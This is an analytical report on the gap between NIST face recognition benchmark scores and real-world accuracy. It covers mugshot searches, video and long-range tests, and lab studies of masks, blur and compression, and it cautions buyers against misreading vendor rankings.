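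The one-to-one test has drawn on a wider range of sources. In 2017 NIST used visa photographs, mugshots, selfies, webcam pictures, wild images and pictures from child exploitation cases. Changes to these sets can alter the scores even when the software has not improved. In 2019 NIST reported that false non-match rates on mugshots were substantially lower than in previous editions because a new set had more accurate identity labels. That set also covered 17 years, so NIST could measure the effects of ageing better. A buyer who compares a 2018 score with one from late 2019 would mistake some of the effect of more accurate labels for better recognition.

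### Misses among good portraits

NIST's best-known results come from using one mugshot to search a gallery of mugshots of 12 million people. The table shows how much the miss rate depends on what counts as a hit and on how many photographs of each person the gallery holds.

| Report | What counts as a hit | Photographs per person | Algorithm | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Right person in the top 50 | All available | Microsoft-5 | 0.06% |
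| 2019 | Right person in first place | All available | NEC-2 | 0.14% |
| 2019 | Right person in first place | Most recent only | NEC-2 | 0.31% |
| 2018 | Right person above a threshold that gives 1 false alert per 1,000 non-mated searches | One | SIAT-1 | 10.7% |

Keeping only the latest photograph of each person more than doubles NEC's misses. Applying the threshold has a far larger effect. The 2018 algorithm Microsoft-4 failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches, but it missed 15.8% with the threshold applied. Both results used the same images and gallery, so the camera caused none of this thirty-five-fold increase.

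With the threshold applied, Microsoft-4 was also no longer the best algorithm, since SIAT-1 missed only 10.7%. A buyer who wants watchlist software could therefore pick the wrong product by reading the ranking for investigations.

In 2018, Grother and colleagues estimated that for at least 10% of mugshots, those with significant ageing or substandard quality, the software often found the right person but with a score no higher than a false match might get. A human then has to decide whether the match is correct. In the 2019 report, the estimate was at least 5%.

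NIST also examined the remaining misses. Its lowest miss rate in 2019, for a gallery of 640,000 people, was 58 misses in 154,549 searches. The failures in the test came from long gaps between photographs, bruised or bandaged faces, second faces such as one printed on a T-shirt, pictures of objects, side views, and clerical errors in the identity labels. When NIST removed the objects, side views and label errors it knew about, NEC-2's miss rate with one photograph per person fell from 0.31% to 0.13%. The corrected rate is a better measure of what the algorithm can do with proper portraits, but a police force would get results closer to the uncorrected rate because its own database will also have some wrong labels.

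At this level, the corrections can change which algorithm ranks first. With one photograph per person and 50 candidates, Microsoft-5 missed 0.21% and NEC-2 missed 0.25%. After the corrections, NEC-2 was ahead by 0.08% to 0.09%. If misses are independent, a count of 58 has a standard error of about 8, so a difference of a few misses between two leading algorithms could also be due to chance and is weak grounds for choosing one.

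### How far accuracy falls on other photographs

NIST cautions that its low error rates come from mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. Its side-view results give a rough idea of how much these conditions matter. According to the 2019 report, a few algorithms could match a side view to a frontal portrait about as accurately as the best software of 2010 matched two frontal portraits. Error rates on frontal portraits in 2018 were about a hundredth of their 2010 level, according to the same report. Together, these findings imply that turning the head by 90 degrees made even the best algorithms miss people roughly a hundred times as often. With a frontal miss rate a little above 0.1%, they would miss the person in more than one side-view search in ten.

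This is an extreme change of angle, and software has improved since then. Only the angle changed, because the police took the side views as carefully as the frontal ones. A face from a security camera may be turned much less but also be small and blurred.

A long gap between photographs can reduce accuracy as much as a change in camera angle. Grother gives results for an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024, which searched a gallery of 1.6 million people photographed on entering a country. When people were first photographed as young teenagers and searched for ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. Recognition worked best for people aged 30 to 60. A missing-person search that relies on an old school photograph is therefore much harder than a mugshot score suggests, even if the new picture is perfect.

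*Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, covers more recent one-to-one results, from January 2026. The company Entrust's algorithm ranked 131st for comparing border photographs with kiosk photographs, 146th for pairs of border photographs, 178th for visa and border photographs, and 181st when the head was turned by at least 45 degrees. Its predecessor had ranked 289th for visa and border photographs. A buyer therefore needs results for the version of the algorithm and the kind of image they plan to use.

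Ranks give little indication of the size of the errors, however. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's algorithm came 112th among more than 350 for pairs of border photographs. With the threshold set for one false match in a million comparisons, it wrongly rejected 1.08% of pairs showing the same person, or about one traveller in 93. That error rate may be acceptable at an airport if an officer is nearby to help.

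The best algorithms now make so few errors on good photographs that their scores are hard to tell apart. In a 2025 presentation, the American vendor ROC argued that NIST should measure one-to-one misses at false match rates of one in 10 million or one in 100 million, where larger differences might appear, but acknowledged that this would take a great deal of data. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one in 100 million requires about 300 million independent comparisons of different people with no false matches. Label errors would also matter more, since a few people recorded under two names could account for most of the apparent false matches.

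ROC also said that one-to-one performance can generalise to nearly every use. Its slides give reason to doubt this, since the ten leading algorithms vary much more in one-to-many mugshot searches than in one-to-one tests. A buyer can't learn from either result how the algorithms perform on images worse than those in the archive.

### Scores in advertising and purchasing

Vendors often present a good NIST score as evidence of how their products perform in the field. ROC (2025) said that its ranking confirmed its position as "the trusted backbone for high-stakes identity operations worldwide". IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in what it called one of the industry's most "operationally relevant" evaluations. On another page, ROC describes the test as using "realistic operating conditions" and "large controlled datasets". The datasets are large and mostly controlled, so they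 do not reproduce the conditions in a street.

Several companies can also truthfully advertise a first place in the same NIST test, because the leader varies with the type of image and search. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* describes the one-to-many results of February 2023. IDEMIA led on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, SenseTime on webcam pictures, NEC on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, and CloudWalk on side views and three kinds of border search. Innovatrics drew attention to its results for webcam pictures and border photographs, so a buyer can at least see what kind of image the claim concerns.

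Academics have used the scores in a similar way. *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, a 2026 article by the British psychologists Ritchie and Gray, cites the 16 algorithms at the top of NIST's table, which all had miss rates below 1% with the false alert rate held at 0.3%. The article does not say which photographs produced these figures or whether British police use any of the 16. It also cites the National Physical Laboratory's 99% hit rate for the software that searches police databases, but that test also used sharp images.

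At a false alert rate of 0.3%, three in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery would return someone, which is three times the limit that the College of Policing suggests for most live deployments. But NIST's galleries can hold millions of people, and the same threshold would produce far fewer false alerts with a watchlist of a few thousand. The figure therefore can't be used for or against the claim that police cameras are accurate until someone adjusts it for the length of the watchlist and measures how much police camera images change it.

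NIST does not claim to approve products. Its reports state that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement, and Grother lists "certification" and "procurement" among the things the benchmarks are not. The people who quote the scores are therefore largely responsible for their misuse. But NIST's disclaimer does not help a police force much if a mugshot score is the only independent evidence a vendor offers.

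The scores can still help a force decide which products to try. In 2018, miss rates in one type of search ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, and Grother and colleagues concluded that buyers should not deploy some developers' algorithms at all. An algorithm that fails on half of good portraits is very unlikely to do well on bad ones. The scores are much less useful for choosing between two algorithms that both have miss rates of 0.2%, since their ranking may change with different images.

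Buyers also need to compare memory use and speed, not just accuracy. In an example from slides by Grother and colleagues, one algorithm needs 148 megabytes of memory and another needs 5.6 gigabytes, while making a template takes 0.5 or 1.4 seconds, depending on the algorithm. Such differences could rule out the more accurate product for software that runs on a phone or has to keep up with a crowd. When a vendor says its algorithm is "99.5% accurate", Grother and colleagues suggest asking about the rank and the size of the database, or about the false acceptance rate. Someone buying software for a street camera would also want to know which photographs the vendor used to measure accuracy.

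Software now tolerates poor images much better than it did, which is a further defence of the scores. With a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm of 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches, and the best of 2018 failed in 0.23%. The best miss rate at one false alert per 1,000 fell less, from 9.7% to 1.6%. Between 2018 and 2023, ROC reduced its miss rate from 31% to below 0.3% with a gallery of the same size and a false alert rate of 1%. Some of that hundredfold gain was catching up, since the leading algorithm of 2018 was already far ahead of ROC's on mugshots, even under a stricter threshold.

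NIST's researchers also say that not all their images are good. Their slides show webcam pictures from the southern border of the United States that the one-to-many test compares with mugshots. Grother's slides allow the head to turn by only about five degrees in a passport photograph. Systems have improved on the webcam images, so it is unreasonable to assume that a system will fail just because its pictures fall short of the passport standard.

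Despite this progress, the algorithms still make errors. Grother's 2026 list of the remaining causes includes very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries. In his demonstration with the 2004 portrait, searches with some photographs of him still failed. For one photograph, no algorithm placed the portrait among its top 50 candidates. For another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15.

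## Tests on video and long-range images

Mugshot tests leave out much of the difficulty of finding a face in a moving crowd. NIST tests this separately in the Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE), in which vendors' software searches for people who walk past cameras without posing. NIST ran the evaluation in 2015 and again in 2024, when it added faces filmed from hundreds of metres away.

Video gives the software many frames of one person, so it can pick the clearest or combine several. But the software also has to follow each face while other people pass in front. If it never finds the face of someone it should recognise, NIST counts that as a miss.

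### The 2015 test

NIST ran 36 prototype algorithms from 16 commercial suppliers on 109 hours of video, according to Identity Week's *NIST report underlines realities in facial video analysis*. The suppliers submitted sealed software libraries, as they do for the tests on still photographs. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) describes the scenes, which included an airport-style boarding gate, a luggage rack, a travel concourse and a sports arena. In most scenes, the software searched for actors whose frontal portraits were in the gallery but who had not been told to face the camera. There were 248 actors at the gate, 64 in the arena and 48 in the main concourse set.

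The choice of algorithm affected accuracy more than anything else. In the clips from the gate, the best algorithm, from NEC, missed 3% of the actors, while four others missed more than 90%. These rates are for a gallery of 480 people and a threshold that allowed ten false positives.

Camera placement came second. NIST compared several arrangements at the arena and on a mock-up of an aircraft boarding bridge, again with 480 people in the gallery. The table gives miss rates for two suppliers. Each row is a separate comparison, so rates are comparable only within a row.

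| Change | NEC | 3M Cogent |
|---|---|---|
| People wait in a queue instead of walking freely | 17% → 9% | 53% → 23% |
| A screen with video and sound draws their attention | 26% → 10% | 53% → 20% |
| Three cameras replace one on the ceiling | 26% → 16% | 53% → 41% |
| Camera height falls from 2.44 to 1.83 metres | 15% → 13% | 63% → 43% |

A screen that showed people live pictures of themselves helped less, because they waved and pulled faces at it.

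At the gate, NEC's algorithms used faces with about 40 pixels between the eyes on average, a third of the 120 that the passport standard requires. Some less accurate algorithms used faces with more than 75 pixels. Faces appeared larger as people approached the camera, but by then people were usually turning away from it. This suggests that a small frontal face can be easier to recognise than a large turned one, although the algorithms also differed in other ways.

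Grother and colleagues concluded that high accuracy on people who are not posing requires one of the best few algorithms, deliberate design of the cameras and their surroundings, a small, well-kept gallery, and field tests to set the threshold. Error rates could approach those for cooperative people only if the images were as good as those from a passport gate, which they called a very difficult goal. Police can choose where to park a camera van, but they can rarely make pedestrians queue or look at a screen.

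Software also misses fewer people when it has more chances to recognise them. At the arena, NEC's miss rate for a single appearance in front of one camera was 14%. When NIST counted a person as found if the software recognised them at any time over a few hours, the rate fell to 2%. This helps an investigator who searches recordings afterwards, but not a shop that needs to know about a thief promptly.

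### Counting errors when several people are in view

In 2015 NIST counted false positives instead of calculating a false alert rate, because it did not know how many people had walked past the cameras. Grother and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a press photograph of Bill Clinton in a crowd. It shows 13 people, but facial skin is visible on only seven, and fewer still are recognisable. The algorithms also disagreed on the number of faces, reporting between 8 and 150 a minute on the same concourse footage.

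For many of the 2024 clips, NIST knew exactly how many people were present, so it could calculate rates. When the software loses track of someone and searches for them several times, as in the example of Marcia, one successful search is enough for a hit. Similarly, Hom and colleagues count only one false positive for a person who is not in the gallery, even if several searches return somebody. Both rates are therefore shares of people in the clips, not of searches.

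In another example, two men appear in a clip and the software makes three searches. One of the men, Julio, is in the gallery. Two searches return him, and NIST counts them as one hit. The other man is not in the gallery, but the third search identifies him as Pedro, which can count as a false positive. NIST usually measures false positives in separate tests, where nobody in the clips is in the gallery.

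This scoring makes algorithms comparable even if they split one walk into different numbers of searches. However, officers might receive three false alerts about a passer-by whom NIST would count once, so there can be more alerts than the rate implies.

NIST may also count a hit for the wrong reason. In most of the 2015 scenes, it checked that the software returned the right name at about the right time, but not that it had found the right face in the picture. Suppose a search returns 20 candidates from a gallery of 480, and ten bystanders are in view with an actor whom the software has missed. If the software picked candidates at random, the chance that none of the bystanders' lists included the actor would be

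(1 − 20/480)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

so the measured miss rate would be about a third too low. Grother and colleagues consider this a pessimistic figure, since software does not pick at random. The effect becomes negligible with 48,000 people in the gallery or a strict threshold.

### Results in 2024

Eleven developers submitted 31 algorithms to the 2024 test. NIST ran them on scenes from 2015 and on new footage. Hom and colleagues compare the lowest miss rate in each year in a table.

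| Scene | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Footage | Best in 2015 | Best in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 18 minutes | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage rack | 4,800 | 1 | 48 minutes | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 133 hours | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 48 hours | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 10 hours | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 12 hours | 62% | 20% |

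These large gains came from better software, since the scenes and cameras were old. The luggage rack scene represented footage from the kind of camera found in banks and small shops, which is mounted high and was never meant for face recognition. The 2017 report's advice on camera placement may therefore matter less for the best current algorithms, at least in scenes like these.

The rows differ in difficulty. The concourse test allows about 0.2 false positives per hour of footage, the arena test 1.5, and the journalism set more than 8. The arena's 3% miss rate also comes from a gallery of only 480 people. In 2015, enlarging the concourse gallery from 480 to 48,000 people raised one NEC algorithm's miss rate from 20% to 35%. The concourse's 5% miss rate is therefore more impressive than the arena's 3%.

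Two details in the table do not match earlier accounts of the 2015 test. The 2017 report gives the best miss rate at the gate, for a gallery of 48,000 people, as 17.7% with one false positive and 8.5% with ten. The table lists 9% with one false positive, which is close to the 2017 report's rate for ten. If the 2024 result allows only one, the software improved more than the table suggests. The footage also adds up to about 204 hours, not the 109 reported for 2015, so the hourly rates above are rough.

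The 0% miss rate at the gate is rounded, so there could have been one miss among the roughly 250 actors. That would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.9%.

Each figure is also the best result from any product tested, whereas a buyer has to pick one product. Even among five of the more accurate suppliers in 2015, between 12% and 32% of searches at the luggage rack failed to put the right person first, depending on the supplier, with 480 people in the gallery.

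Television footage remained the hardest. Professional crews film it with good lighting and focus, but celebrities often turn their heads far from the camera, and the reference pictures are unposed too. Even with a gallery of fewer than 1,000 people and a high rate of false positives allowed, the best algorithm missed one person in five.

More detailed results would help buyers judge individual products. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) gave the turn of 2025 as the date for the full public report, and Hom and colleagues later moved it to the middle of that year. In May 2026 NIST's page for the test still listed no report. ROC, one of the developers that took part, has urged NIST to add FIVE to its continuous tests because it believes errors on uncontrolled images are still falling quickly. If so, results for software submitted in 2024 may already understate the accuracy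 of what the same companies now sell.

### Faces seen through hundreds of metres of air

Air blurs and distorts images of distant faces because moving pockets of warm and cool air bend light by different amounts. A longer lens enlarges the image but does not remove the distortion. The effect depends on the weather and terrain, so a camera 650 metres away may give a clear picture at one time and a useless one at another.

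NIST tested long-range recognition on cooperative people filmed through long lenses at 300, 650 and 1,000 metres, using a gallery of 48,000 and a threshold set for a false alert rate of 1%. Hom and colleagues report that recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but that accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Results again varied widely between algorithms.

With a list of 4,800 people, the same threshold would give a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,000, the College of Policing's suggested limit. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to surveillance is that the subjects cooperated. A person who does not know about a camera 300 metres away has no reason to face it, and these tests do not show how much that would reduce accuracy.

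### BRIAR: faces and bodies from masts and drones

The new long-range footage is closely linked to a US research programme called Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, runs BRIAR and also paid for part of FIVE 2024. The programme aims to recognise people up to 1,000 metres away, using cameras on masts and on drones flying as high as 400 metres. At these distances and angles the face may be too small or too steeply tilted to use, so the software also analyses body shape and gait, the way a person walks.

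*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, one of the systems built for the programme. It finds each person and tracks them through the clip. A classifier then predicts whether removing the turbulence would help, because restoration can add false details that change a face's apparent identity. Separate networks turn the face, gait and body shape into templates. The system compares each template with the gallery and combines the scores, giving less weight to poor-quality sources.

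FarSight accepted 34.1 percentage points more true pairs than its earlier version in one-to-one comparisons at a false match rate of 0.1%. In searches with a false alert rate of 1%, misses fell by 34.3%. The methods are improving quickly, but a system that improves greatly on a weak predecessor can still make many errors. FarSight processes about seven frames a second on a powerful graphics card, slower than most cameras record.

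BRIAR's training data are unusually extensive, with about 211,000 videos and 665,000 images of 3,194 people. The government and five research teams filmed them, mostly at distances of up to 500 to 1,000 metres. FarSight's developers could therefore train it on the kinds of footage used in the test. An ordinary product not trained on such images may do much worse.

The test galleries also hold more images of each person than a police watchlist does. Liu and colleagues list two kinds of gallery, and the kind called "blended" has on average about 57 photographs and 11 videos of each person. NIST's mast and drone test uses blended galleries that average 559 people. A police force that has one custody photograph of each wanted person should expect more misses. In the 2015 arena test, adding two angled portraits to each frontal one reduced the share of actors missing from Morpho's top ten candidates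 from 19% to 10%.

### Scores by mission

A single accuracy figure for BRIAR would mostly reflect its easier footage. Of the 7,260 clips in the test that Liu and colleagues used, 5,921 are control clips, which in BRIAR come from ground-level cameras less than 75 metres away. If software improved on these clips but got worse on drone footage, its overall score could still rise.

*Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate score for each "mission", a use such as watching an entrance or identifying people from a drone. The team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, divided BRIAR footage into ten missions and ran five systems on them.

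| Mission | Distance | People | Clips or other samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, cameras at eye level | 3.8–17.2 m | 256 | 2,282 |
| Close-range face | 3.8 m | 245 | 1,199 |
| Close-range body | 3.8 m | 250 | 1,719 |
| Long-range face | over 250 m | 226 | 1,351 |
| Long-range body | over 250 m | 258 | 3,166 |
| Medium to high turbulence | over 250 m | 232 | 3,272 |
| Elevated cameras | 5.8–12.9 m | 242 | 1,532 |
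| Drones | varied | 44 | 238 |
| Gait | over 3.8 m | 260 | 3,744 |
| No usable face | over 5.8 m | 260 | 2,078 |

Accuracy was very high at close range and lower at long range. On the long-range body mission, most systems did better with the body alone than with the face alone, and combining face, body and gait improved results further. The systems also did surprisingly well on clips without a usable face. With images from elevated cameras and drones, they clearly outperformed an older baseline system, but the comparison is weak because nobody had updated the baseline for steep angles.

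The proposal makes the relevant result easier for a buyer to find. Someone who wants to put cameras on a rooftop can look at the elevated mission and ignore a high average that depends on eye-level cameras. The proposal also shows where there is little evidence. The drone mission has only 44 people, so a hit rate of 80% would have a standard error of about six percentage points if the tester treated each person as one independent observation, or under three if every clip were independent.

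A single mission can still cover too wide a range of conditions. The long-range missions include distances from 250 metres to the test's limit of 500 metres, and NIST's results suggest that accuracy can change greatly over a few hundred metres. Missions also overlap, since the long-range body clips include the long-range face clips. The difference between two missions' scores therefore does not isolate the effect of one condition. The "face included" label is also loose, since it requires a head at least 20 pixels high but allows it to be turned by up to 110 degrees, which is past full profile.

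The error measure is a bigger problem for watchlist use. Aykac and colleagues compare systems at a false match rate of 1% for each pair of images or clips. If comparisons were independent, searching a gallery of 559 people at that rate would return a false match for 99.6% of passers-by who are not in it. At the 0.1% rate used in FarSight's one-to-one result, it would still do so for 43%. A system can therefore do well in one-to-one comparisons on its mission and still be unusable for searching a crowd. Each mission needs its own search results, measured at the gallery size and false alert rate the user intends.

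### Staged footage and real crowds

Each BRIAR participant was recorded on only one day. Participants changed clothes between the gallery and test recordings so that software couldn't match them by clothing, but their hair, weight and age stayed the same. Many of the reference portraits in FIVE 2015 also came from the same day as the video. Grother and colleagues expected photographs 30 days old to make little difference compared with the other sources of error. But custody photographs may be many years old, and NIST found in its mugshot tests that such gaps can severely raise miss rates.

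Aykac and colleagues cut their recordings into clips of one person doing one activity, which removes much of the problem of following people in a crowd. They split the data by person, so no one appears in both the training and test sets, but footage from the same site and cameras could be in both. Software that recognises new people at a familiar site may not do as well at a new one, as the tissue-slide results from unfamiliar hospitals suggest.

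NIST's clips contain more people, but the software it tests does not have to keep up with a live feed. The 2024 rules allow 1.5 seconds on one processor core for each person in each frame. At 24 frames a second, an algorithm could spend 36 seconds on one second of video of a single person. A live system has to use more processors, use faster software or skip frames, and skipping frames might miss the only one in which someone looked up.

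NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* describes the people in these tests as generally neither cooperating nor actively trying to avoid recognition, and it excludes the detection of evasion from the test. Someone who knows about a camera can wear a mask or keep their head down, and Grother and colleagues note that such methods can be completely effective. People on a police watchlist have more reason than most to use them, so even a miss rate that is accurate for ordinary pedestrians may understate how often a system misses people on the watchlist.

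## Laboratory experiments with degraded images

A miss in a video test seldom has one identifiable cause, because a person who passes a street camera in a mask may also be far away, blurred and looking down. To separate these causes in the laboratory, researchers take good photographs of known people, use software to change one property, and run the same comparisons again. Any change in the error rate then comes from that property, but the result applies to real cameras only if the software degrades images much as those cameras do.

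### Face masks

The largest experiment on covered faces dates from the COVID-19 pandemic. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 one-to-one algorithms submitted to NIST before developers expected it to test masked faces. They drew masks digitally on photographs of travellers entering the United States, then compared these with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. They varied the mask's colour, shape and height on the nose. The test used 6.2 million images of a million people.

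With the threshold set for one false match in 100,000 comparisons, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked travellers and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid about 70% of the face. Some other algorithms missed fewer than 1% of bare faces but between 20% and 50% of masked ones, so a buyer could not have used the ordinary scores to tell which products would work on masked faces. Some algorithms often failed at an earlier stage and made no template from a masked photograph.

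Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms. The table shows how many times more often the median algorithm missed a masked face than an unmasked one.

| Top of the mask | Submitted before the pandemic | Submitted from mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Typical position on the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
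| Near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

Some developers cut their miss rates on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten. NIST did not know which algorithms were designed to handle masks, but such fast improvement suggests that several were. The best algorithms still missed 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about the same share of unmasked faces that the best algorithms missed in mid-2017. Test results for one kind of image degradation can therefore go out of date within months, though owners who do not update their software keep the old error rate.

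### Small and blurred faces

The ISO/IEC standard for face images requires at least 90 pixels between the eyes, according to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022). In laboratory tests, accuracy collapses only at resolutions far below that. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) shrank one mugshot in each of 320 pairs and enlarged it again by ordinary interpolation. They gave the pairs to 100 untrained people and to ArcFace, a widely used open-source recognition method, with its threshold set for one false match in 10,000.

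| Pixels between the pupils | True pairs ArcFace accepted | Pairs of strangers ArcFace rejected | Correct answers from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 93.8% | 66.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 96.9% | 63.5% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 50.7% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 34.4% | 35.9% |

Each row has only 32 true pairs and 32 pairs of strangers, so 93.8% means two errors. Merino and colleagues also chose hard pairs, taking strangers whose full-size photographs got high scores and true pairs whose photographs got low ones. This probably explains why ArcFace accepted more pairs of strangers than true pairs at five pixels. Only the coarse appearance of a face remains at that size, and the strangers may have looked more alike than the true pairs.

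At ten pixels, participants did no better than guessing, yet their average certainty was 77% on a scale where "probably" counts as half certain. Human review may therefore add little protection when the face is very small. Trained examiners might do better, but the experiment did not include any.

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, ran searches with a collection of mugshots of about 26,000 people. They shrank the probe images in steps from 224 pixels wide to 28, which probably leaves around ten pixels between the eyes. At the smallest size, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women, compared with just over 1% at the strongest blur. Two other networks showed the same pattern, even though their developers had designed the training to account for image quality.

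These experiments skip face detection, which a real system must perform. Bhatta and colleagues supplied faces that were already located and aligned, whereas a detector in the street may discard a face that small or blurred. Merino and colleagues cite guidance from a US forensic standards body that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. ArcFace still worked at ten pixels, so images in the recommended range leave some room for other defects.

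*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that sunglasses reduced accuracy about as much as noticeable blur, or as shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels. When the researchers combined sunglasses with either defect, the scores for pairs of images of the same person moved almost twice as far as with one defect alone. With both sunglasses and blur, one network ranked the wrong person first for 4.5% of the white women in the test. Adding up error rates from experiments on single defects may therefore underestimate the errors on a picture that has several.

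### When false matches rise

Bhatta and colleagues searched only for people who were in the gallery, so the errors they call false positives were cases where a stranger outscored the right person. Blur and low resolution caused these errors by lowering the right person's score, while strangers' scores hardly changed. In an investigation without a threshold, this puts the wrong face at the top of the examiner's list. A watchlist camera with a fixed threshold would more often return no match, so the same degradation would cause misses without adding false alerts.

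Experiments that used a threshold mostly gave the same result. In NIST's test, false match rates usually fell, by less than half, when only the face in the probe image was masked. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in a gallery of 167. Misses increased as the images got worse, most steeply with blur and low resolution, while false positives were most common near full quality. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. But low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false positives, which is consistent with NIST's anecdotal reports about overexposed photographs.

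When both the probe and the reference photographs showed masked faces, most algorithms in NIST's test produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. A threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000 would instead allow between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate regardless of which photographs had masks.

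*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) offers an explanation. If each template is treated as a point in space, clear photographs of one person lie close together. As faces became unrecognisable, their templates gathered in a separate cluster, even when the faces looked quite different from one another. Two bad pictures of different people can therefore be much closer together than a bad picture and a good picture of the same person.

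The source of the watchlist photographs therefore matters to police. A blurred image of a passer-by should cause few false alerts when compared with sharp custody portraits, but could cause many more if the watchlist includes stills from security cameras. A test that degrades only the probe images would not detect this problem.

### Compression

Cameras and networks compress images to save space, and compression discards detail even if the number of pixels stays the same. Grother, Ngan and Hom (2025), in *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*, studied the extreme case of portraits small enough to fit in a printed barcode. They reduced 465,352 mugshots to between 600 and 1,200 bytes and compared them with 1.25 million untouched ones. The originals had a median size of about 34,000 bytes. At around one kilobyte, accuracy fell only slightly. NIST recommended 960 bytes, a width of 96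 pixels, the WebP format and a recent recognition algorithm.

Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, found that compressing studio portraits to 1,024 bytes did little harm to face recognition with most modern formats, but that accuracy dropped sharply at 512 bytes. At that smaller size and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, WebP missed 6% of pairs of images of the same person, while four other formats, including ordinary JPEG, missed between 28% and 98%. Hurtik and Sochor work for the vendor Innovatrics and were also testing their own format, which missed 1.8%.

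In one experiment, compression improved matching. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) compared good frontal photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. The software missed 32 true pairs with the original images, 22 after JPEG compression and 5 with the newer JPEG AI format. The paper attributes the improvement to compression filtering out noise.

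A deployed system might gain less. The researchers set a new threshold for each format, lowering it from 0.586 for the originals to 0.517 for JPEG AI, whereas a deployed system usually keeps one threshold for all images. Each threshold was also based on only eight false matches, so a few unusual pairs of strangers could have changed the result.

### Artificial damage and real damage

Masks allow the most direct comparison of real and simulated degradation, because researchers can photograph people in real masks and also draw masks on photos of their bare faces. *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (2021) measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally common. For ArcFace, it was 59% lower with drawn masks than with real ones, and for a commercial product, 41% lower. Differences in pose or lighting may account for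 part of the gap, because the real masks had to be photographed separately.

Tests with drawn masks can also rank products in the wrong order, which could lead a buyer to choose one that does worse on real masks. In *Masked Face Recognition* (2021), an older network called SphereFace had an equal error rate of 15.6% with real masks, compared with 18.9% for another called VGGFace. With drawn masks, SphereFace's rate was almost the same, at 15.4%, while VGGFace's fell to 7.7%.

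NIST's researchers had listed possible reasons for such a gap. Their digital masks had a uniform colour and fitted each face, whereas real ones have patterns, shadows and loose edges. A real dark mask can also make a camera brighten the whole picture and overexpose the skin around the eyes. Adding a mask to a finished photograph does not reproduce this effect, because the camera has already set the exposure.

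The same artificial damage does more harm to photographs taken under less controlled conditions. When Hurtik and Sochor reduced the file size from 1,024 to 512 bytes, the miss rate of their own format rose from 1.3% to 1.8% on studio portraits and from 2.9% to 6.9% on everyday photographs. WebP missed about three and a half times as many true pairs as their format on both sets, so the relative advantage was more consistent than the error rates. Experiments on portraits may therefore identify a better method but greatly understate how often it will fail.

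Using generated faces simplifies the test further. Cuellar and colleagues could turn thousands of heads by exact amounts, which would be very expensive with volunteers. But each true pair consisted of a generated face and an edited version of it. The experiment therefore left out the differences in age, expression and hairstyle that can appear when police compare photographs taken on different days with different cameras. Its curves are better evidence about which defects matter most than about how many suspects a search would miss.

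Collections such as SCface, TinyFace and QMUL-SurvFace contain faces that were already small or poor in quality when recorded. They have their own weaknesses for experiments, because distance, blur, angle and compression vary together and there is no perfect version of each picture for comparison. In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) found two distinct groups in a set of very low-resolution faces. One lay close to the cluster of unrecognisable faces, so an average for the whole set would describe neither group well.

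Images in working databases vary widely. *NIST FRVT Quality Assessment* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) used one NEC algorithm to search a gallery of 1.6 million people with photographs from 11 US immigration and border sources. All searches used the same threshold, and the photographs in each pair were taken no more than five years apart. The miss rate ranged from 0.4% to 28%, depending on the source. The sources photographed different people, and wrong identity labels may have raised some of the rates, but no experiment that tested a single defect on portraits would have predicted such a range.

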